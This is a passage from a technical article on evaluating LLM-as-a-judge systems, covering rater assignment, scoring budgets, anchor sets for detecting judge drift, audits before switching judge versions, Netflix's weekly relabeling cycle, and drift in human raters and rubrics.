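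Among proposals for the same question, comparisons made with strong confidence after discussion had 68% agreement, while the other five combinations of confidence and stage had 42% to 59%. The 68% may be partly due to luck, because it is based on only 65 comparisons and the highest of six noisy figures is usually somewhat too high. Across all confidence levels, agreement went from 53% before discussion to 49% after, so discussion alone did not help.

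A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the model could not search the web. Experts might agree more if they had more time, so 77% is better read as the agreement rate of experts working quickly than as an upper limit.

### Assigning raters to topics

When specialists score only their own field, differences between topics can't be separated from differences between raters. If two doctors agree on 90% of medical answers and two lawyers on 75% of legal answers, the legal answers may be harder to judge, or one of the lawyers may be careless. Having the same four people score more answers in their own fields would not show which explanation is right.

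The labels in TASTE have a similar problem. Of the 92 labels, 38 came from one researcher and 79 from three, because the benchmark used only strongly confident judgments. A model that did badly on proposals about one subfield might only disagree with the researcher who felt most confident about that subfield. Baig and colleagues recommend organizing future studies around researchers' narrower areas of expertise. This should give better labels, but it would make it even harder to separate the effect of the field from the effect of the rater.

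Suppose a project has three specialists each in medicine, law and finance. Two simple measures would help:

- Each output goes to two of the three specialists in its field, and the pairs rotate. If Ana agrees poorly with both Ben and Chloe, but Ben and Chloe agree well with each other, the problem is more likely to be Ana than the topic.
- All nine people also score a common set of, say, 20 outputs on a criterion that needs no specialist knowledge, such as clarity. If the lawyers fail many more of these than the doctors do, they are probably stricter in general.

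The common set has limits, because a lawyer who is strict about clarity may be lenient about legal accuracy, and asking doctors to judge legal accuracy would only add noise. A judge can serve as another link only if it is equally strict on every topic, and M-GATE's judges were not equally strict in every language.

Human raters who skip outputs can inflate agreement, just as an LLM judge that abstains can. The TASTE instructions reasonably let researchers skip questions outside their expertise, but Arize advises checking whether missing scores are concentrated in difficult examples.

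### More items or more raters

A project with a budget for 300 human scores could have one person score 300 outputs or ten people each score the same 30. The best choice depends on what the developer wants to estimate.

Suppose half the outputs truly fail. On 80% of outputs, each rater has a 2% chance of being wrong, and on the other 20%, which are hard to judge, a 40% chance. Two raters will then agree on 87% of outputs. The table gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for different ways to spend the 300 scores:

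| Raters per output | Outputs | Error in the failure rate | Error in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 2.9 | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 150 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 60 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 8.0 | 3.6 |

One rater per output gives the most precise failure rate but no information about agreement. Two or three raters per output work about equally well for measuring agreement. Ten raters form 45 pairs on each output, but all those pairs judge the same 30 outputs, which may happen to include too many or too few hard ones.

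It is often sensible to have two people score some outputs and one person score the rest. With 100 outputs in each group, the errors are 3.4 points for the failure rate and 3.3 for agreement. The outputs scored by two people should be a random sample from each topic rather than the ones that looked difficult.

Some analyses, such as the replacement test by Omar and colleagues, need more raters. With three human labels on each of about 100 items per topic, running the test separately in 20 topics would take about 6,000 human scores. Most projects will therefore have to limit it to the topics where a wrong score would do the most harm.

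## Agreement over time

Overall agreement can fall when the mix of topics changes, even if every rater is as careful as before. Suppose a judge and a panel of people score 200 of a chatbot's answers every month, and they agree on 95% of cookery answers and 75% of legal answers in both May and June. If the share of legal answers rises from 20% in May to 50% in June, overall agreement falls from 91% to 85%. Applying May's mix of topics to June's figures for each topic brings it back to 91%.

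The mix of topics is one of six things that can move such a series:

| What changed | What to keep | What a developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's outputs | Fixed items with fixed human labels, which the judge rescores regularly | The judge's scores move on new outputs but not on the fixed items |
| The judge's model or prompt | The same fixed items, and a log of model versions, prompts and settings | The judge's scores move on the fixed items too |
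| The human raters | Old items hidden among new ones, with the rater, date and order of every score | People give old items different labels |
| The rubric | Every version of the text, and some items scored under both versions | The same people score the same items differently |
| The label inventory | The list of labels on offer for each item | Agreement recovers after merging new labels back into the old ones |
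| The mix of topics | The topic of each item | Agreement within each topic stays the same |

A provider can update a model without announcing it, so a log of model versions isn't enough to rule out that the LLM judge has changed. An improvement in the chatbot can also look like a problem with the raters, since kappa tends to fall as failures become rarer.

### A worse chatbot or a changed judge

An *anchor set* is a fixed group of items, with fixed human labels, that a judge scores repeatedly. If a chatbot's average score falls, rescoring the anchors can show whether the drop comes from the judge, because changes to the chatbot can't affect answers it has already given.

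Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a continuous test on this idea. A cheap judge scores every output, a stronger judge scores about 30% of them, and a main monitor watches for a decline. After every fifth output, the strong judge also rescores one anchor, picked at random. A second monitor tracks the gap between that score and the human label, and keeps a running evidence score that starts at 1:

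new evidence = old evidence × (1 + bet × (usual gap − current gap))

The gap is (judge's score − human label + 1)/2, which keeps it between 0 and 1. The usual gap is the original judge's average gap over all the anchors. The bet controls how fast the evidence grows, and the monitor sets it using only earlier anchors. This formula tests for a harsher judge, and a second one with the sign reversed tests for a more lenient judge.

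If the judge becomes 0.1 harsher on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap falls by 0.05. With a bet of 1, each anchor then multiplies the evidence by 1.05, so the evidence passes 40 and triggers an alarm after 76 anchors, or 380 outputs. Real scores are noisier. If half the anchors multiplied the evidence by 1.15 and half by 0.95, the alarm would come after just over 80 anchors.

The threshold of 40 is chosen to keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%. If the judge hasn't changed, each anchor multiplies the evidence by 1 on average, and an evidence score has at most a 1 in 40 chance of reaching 40, however long the monitoring continues. Two criteria and two directions give four evidence scores, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 4/40, or 10%. Li's experiments with five criteria use a threshold of 100 for the same 10% limit.

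A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new outputs, so both monitors may raise an alarm. Li therefore adds a *guard window*, a waiting period after an alarm from the main monitor. There are three possible verdicts:

- "None" means that neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- "Judge" means that the anchor monitor raised an alarm before the main monitor did, or within the guard window afterwards.
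- "System" means that the main monitor raised an alarm and the anchor monitor did not do so by the end of the window.

Suppose the window is 300 outputs and the main alarm occurs at output 900. An anchor alarm at output 1,100 would give the verdict "judge". If there were no anchor alarm by output 1,200, the verdict would be "system".

### How well the test works

Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, using real judge scores for chatbot answers and for summaries. The change came after 300 outputs. Except where the table gives other values, Li used 200 anchors, and the judge rescored one anchor after every five outputs.

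| Change | Result counted | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New judge version | Detected as a judge change | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New judge version, with 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 outputs | Detected as a judge change | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt, window of 50 | Verdict "judge" | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter judge prompt, window of 300 | Verdict "judge" | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
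| Worse outputs, same judge | Verdict "system" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

The version change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave average scores at most 0.07 higher on any criterion. For chatbot answers, detecting this small change took a median of 498 outputs. The paper gives the detection rate as 60 of 60 in one place and 97% in another, probably because two of the alarms came before the change. None of these runs ended in the verdict "system", but this is weak evidence for the method because the main monitor looks only for declines, and a more lenient judge raises scores.

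The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers scores. In half of those 120 streams, the outputs also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict. This applies to 53 of the 110 successes for chatbot answers. The verdict "judge" therefore doesn't mean the chatbot is fine, so a developer should check the chatbot again after correcting the judge.

With too few anchors, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the system, which can be worse than missing the change. When Li made the judge 0.25 harsher and used only 50 anchors, rescoring one every 20 outputs, 48 of 60 streams of chatbot answers got the incorrect verdict "system". A developer who trusted that verdict might withdraw a good update.

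### Continuous monitoring and false alarms

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary significance test on the most recent anchor scores whenever a new one arrives. Li calls this rolling z-test the industry default. It raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers and 67% of unchanged streams of summaries, compared with 3% for the evidence score. False alarms accumulate with repeated tests, just as they do when testing many topics, and 27 independent tests at the 5% level have a 75% chance of raising at least one. The evidence score avoids this because its 10% false-alarm limit covers the whole monitoring period, however often someone checks it.

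Li also tried Page-Hinkley, an older method for detecting changes, after calibrating it on separate unchanged streams. It kept false alarms on chatbot answers to 8%, but it detected only 8% of the version changes.

A monitor that tracks only the overall average can miss a decline in one topic. In one experiment, only the helpfulness of creative-writing answers got worse. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the milder form of this decline, while separate monitors for each topic and criterion detected it in 73% of streams when the strong judge scored 30% of outputs. A drop of 0.3 in one of six equally common topics lowers the overall average by only 0.05, which is no more than the margin Li's monitor allows for calibration error.

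The anchor monitor pools all six topics because splitting its 200 anchors by topic would leave few in each. This makes it harder to detect a judge that becomes stricter only about code.

### Replacing a judge

Li's anchor monitor tracks the average gap, so it could miss a new judge that scores some answers higher and others lower. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy. In this invented example, an old judge and three possible replacements score the same four research proposals:

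| | A | B | C | D | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | |
| Moved origin | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Adjust the scores using anchors |
| Changed order | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | Rescore old items with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Lost resolution | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Don't use the new judge |

The judge whose ranking changed has the same average score as the old one, 5.5, but its top two proposals are A and C instead of C and D. No adjustment based only on the old scores can reliably predict the new ranking, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new scores.

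Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on machine learning proposals. They used 48 anchor proposals, including 12 known to be sound and 12 known to be flawed, and a larger pool of others. Shifts are in standard deviations.

| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift on anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
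| Shift on other proposals | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Two of the three new versions were more lenient, so a developer can't assume that newer judges are stricter. In Sunkavalli's essay study, too, some updates made scoring more lenient and others made it stricter.

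Zhang and Yang classify the change between Qwen versions mainly as a shift in the scale's starting point, and the change between Gemma versions as a change in how proposals are ranked. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to every score would narrow the gap between versions for one group and widen it for the other.

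For both judges, a straight-line adjustment removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals moved. This is a serious problem for Gemma, because a second run showed much the same movements (reliability 0.81). Qwen's reliability was only 0.25, so most of its variation was noise that no adjustment could remove.

The new Mistral no longer separated most proposals by score, giving 93% of them the same one. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and it listed more defects for flawed anchors than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the problem didn't occur when it scored code. A judge therefore needs to be tested with the prompt it will use and on the kind of item it will score.

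The 59% turnover in Mistral's top 30% is less informative than it looks. When nearly all scores are tied, the top 30% depends mostly on how the software breaks ties. In another analysis in the paper, turnover for the three pairs was between 34% and 52%. Even without a new version, running Qwen twice replaced 24% to 29% of its top 30%. After subtracting this kind of noise, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of turnover to the new version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

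### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new version scores anything important. Both versions score the anchors, and the developer asks three questions in order:

1. Does the new judge give more than half the anchors the same score, or do its scores for sound and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations? If so, don't use it.
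2. Do the two versions rank the anchors less consistently than each version does when run twice? If so, rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions disagree on pass or fail for more than 10% of anchors? If so, adjust the scores.

They set these thresholds after seeing results for the three open-weight pairs, then tried the audit on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The new version was stricter but still separated good proposals from bad ones, and the two versions disagreed on pass or fail for 12.5% of anchors. The audit recommended adjusting the scores. On 220 other proposals, the adjustment cut disagreement from 33% to 19%, which still leaves many decisions changed.

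This trial left out the question about ranking. The two GPT versions had a rank correlation of 0.85 on the anchors, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for repeat runs of each version, so the rule would have required rescoring, as it would have for Qwen. The rule seems too sensitive without a minimum difference, because almost any new version will rank items a little differently.

### When the outputs change but the judge doesn't

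Even an unchanged judge can start to agree less with human raters if it is given different kinds of outputs to score. Anchors can't reveal this because they stay the same.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, simulated a shift in scores over time using German and English conversations between customers and a shopping chatbot, which people had scored from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. They arranged the conversations into streams of 500 turns, with the mix of scores changing abruptly after turn 214. At intervals, they retuned the LLM judge's prompt using human scores from earlier in the stream.

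With one retuning method, a stronger model wrote several new versions of the rubric and the researchers kept whichever worked best on recent turns. In one type of stream, the typical error of a GPT-5.4-nano judge was 0.37 points just before the change and 0.66 just after it. The second figure was about 12% higher than the error with the original prompt, without retuning. Two more rounds of retuning reduced the error to 0.52. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubric had become too specialized to the earlier conversations, though they didn't test this explanation.

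Retuning when recent errors passed a threshold usually worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule. With the best of four settings, the error over the whole stream was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for the schedule. However, the simulation supplied a human score immediately after every turn, whereas a real project has to decide which outputs people should score.

### A weekly cycle at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix makes that choice. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, such as its similarity to a film the viewer has watched. An LLM judge passes or fails each explanation on three required criteria. The model revises a failed explanation up to three times, and the system drops it if it still doesn't pass.

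The judge assesses hundreds of thousands of explanations a week, and people relabel about 300 of them. The sample covers explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, and it includes extra explanations for new titles. At least three people label each one, and the majority label is the standard. The cycle then has four steps:

1. Compare the judge and each person with the majority on three measures: the share of bad explanations rejected, the share of good ones passed, and the share of bad ones rejected for the right reason.
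2. Raise an alert if the judge is more than two standard deviations below the average person on any measure, either overall or for new titles.
3. After an alert, have a language model revise the judge's rubric, using old and new examples where the judge's verdict or reason was wrong.
4. Have people review the new rubric before it goes live, and keep the old one so that the team can return to it.

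The alert threshold falls when people disagree more, so that the LLM judge isn't penalized in weeks when the explanations are hard to rate. But a careless human rater also lowers it. If three people reject 95%, 90% and 88% of bad explanations, the judge must reject at least 84%, but if the third person rejects only 70%, the threshold drops to 59%. Adding a fixed minimum would keep the threshold from falling too far.

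The small number of bad explanations is another problem. If 30 of the 300 explanations are bad and the judge rejects 24 of those 30, its true rejection rate for bad explanations could be from about 63% to 90%. It may take several weeks of data to notice a moderate decline, especially for new titles.

During a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers, the judge never triggered an alert. This is reassuring about the judge, but it means the team has not yet used the retuning and rollback steps on a live alert.

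Kong and colleagues also suggest that a sustained fall in the share of first drafts that pass would indicate a problem with the model that writes the explanations rather than with the judge. But the judge becoming stricter could also cause the fall, and they would need anchors to tell the two apart.

The weekly reviews uncovered faults that agreement figures did not show. Some explanations passed or failed depending on how confidently they were worded. Comparisons between stand-up comedy specials sometimes relied on shared tags even though the specials had very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met all three criteria but were still confusing. Human raters and the LLM judge can agree perfectly on such cases if the rubric doesn't mention the fault. When a pattern recurred, the team's writing experts revised the guidelines.

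### Drift in human raters

Human raters' standards can also change during a project. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs and choose criteria for automated checks. As the practitioners graded more outputs, they redefined some criteria and added or removed others, and several changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. One participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Regrading the first batch after the rubric has settled also makes sense.

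Researchers can measure how consistent annotators are over time by having them relabel items without telling them which ones are repeats. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of an irritating sentence pattern in research papers, two annotators each relabeled 80 items this way. One gave the same label as before to 61 items (76%) and the other to 67 (84%).

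A judge can match a rater's labels more often than the rater repeats them, so self-agreement figures don't set a direct limit on how well a judge can do. Suppose a rater has a settled view on a yes-or-no question but departs from it at random on 14% of items in each round of labeling. The rater will repeat 76% of their labels from one round to the next, but a judge that always followed the settled view would match 86% of the labels in either round.

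Hidden repeats may also miss a gradual change in how often someone uses a label. The second annotator in that study called 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another labeled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the change affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the percentages.

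Drift can affect one part of a task and not another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task months later. The second time, the expert put the boundaries in much the same places but chose different labels. A project that asks people to mark faulty passages and name the fault should therefore check the consistency of the marking and the naming separately.

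A whole panel can become stricter without its members agreeing any less with one another. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) had annotators label the same texts before and after a long annotation job, then calculated alpha both between annotators and between each person's earlier and later labels, which can reveal such a shift. If annotators agree more with one another after the job but have moved away from their own earlier labels, they have probably settled on a new standard, and the early labels may need replacing.

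How a person scores can change even within a single session. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) extends the Rasch models described earlier so that a score can depend partly on the quality of the previous item. The extended model also accounts for raters getting better or worse at telling items apart as they learn or tire. Fitting it requires a record of the order in which each person scored the items. Even without this model, giving each person the items in a different random order stops these effects from consistently favouring one chatbot.

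### Changing rubrics and labels

When a rubric changes, the simplest way to measure the effect is to have the same people score some old items under both versions. Suppose a chatbot's pass rate falls from 80% to 70% in the month that a stricter rubric comes in. If people pass 80 of 100 old answers under the old rubric and 72 under the new one, the rubric probably accounts for about 8 of the 10 points. That estimate is uncertain by at least 5 points either way, so the remaining 2 points don't show that the chatbot got worse.

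If a developer replaces "wrong tone" with "condescending" and "too casual", agreement may fall just because raters have to make a finer distinction. Merging the new labels for the analysis gives a fairer comparison with earlier months, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that a longer list prompts people to notice more faults.

At Netflix, the human labels and the judge's rubrics both come from the same guidelines, so one revision can change both. Agreement between people and the judge may then stay at 90% while both become much stricter. Pass rates from before and after a revision are comparable only if some explanations have labels under both versions.

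The meaning of a criterion can also shift while its wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) discusses this shift during training, when a model's answers change as it learns to score well on a rubric. "Gives enough detail" may mean something different once every answer is two pages long. The survey suggests scoring a fixed set of answers repeatedly and measuring drift as 1 minus the correlation between the current and original scores.

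This measure has two weaknesses. Like any correlation, it doesn't detect when a judge becomes stricter by the same amount on every answer. Because it uses fixed answers, it can detect a change in the judge but not a problem that appears only with the new, longer answers. Reporting the average change in score would fix the first weakness, but fixing the second requires people to label some recent answers.

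### Limits of anchor sets

Anchors become outdated. For example, if medical advice changes, an answer that people correctly passed last year may now deserve to fail. A judge that applies the new advice will disagree with the old label, and Li's method will count this as evidence that the judge has drifted. Li recommends relabeling anchors periodically against the current standard. It is safest to replace only some anchors at a time and have the same version of the judge score both the old and new sets, so that the change of anchors isn't mistaken for a change in the judge.

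Anchors may also differ from the outputs that a judge normally scores, so an anchor set can overstate or understate the effect of a new judge. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.11 on other proposals, although the intervals around both figures are wide. For the switch to GPT-5.5, the shift was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on other proposals.

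The choice of anchors matters most when a judge's strictness depends on quality. In the Gemma figures, the shift was +0.80 for weak proposals, −0.20 for average ones and −0.43 for strong ones. An anchor set with equal numbers of each would show an average shift of +0.06. If half the anchors were weak and the rest evenly divided, the average would be +0.24 for the same judge. Reporting the shift separately for each quality group, or weighting the groups to match current outputs, keeps the result from depending on the mix of anchors.

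The number of anchors needed depends on the size of the change to be detected. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 were usually enough for their audit if the set included both sound and flawed proposals. Li needed 200 to reliably detect a shift of less than 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale.

As with replacement tests, developers should keep anchors out of the data they use to tune a judge, or agreement on the anchors could stay high after it has fallen on other outputs. They also need regular human labels on a random sample of recent outputs, because a new kind of request may cause errors that old items can't reveal.
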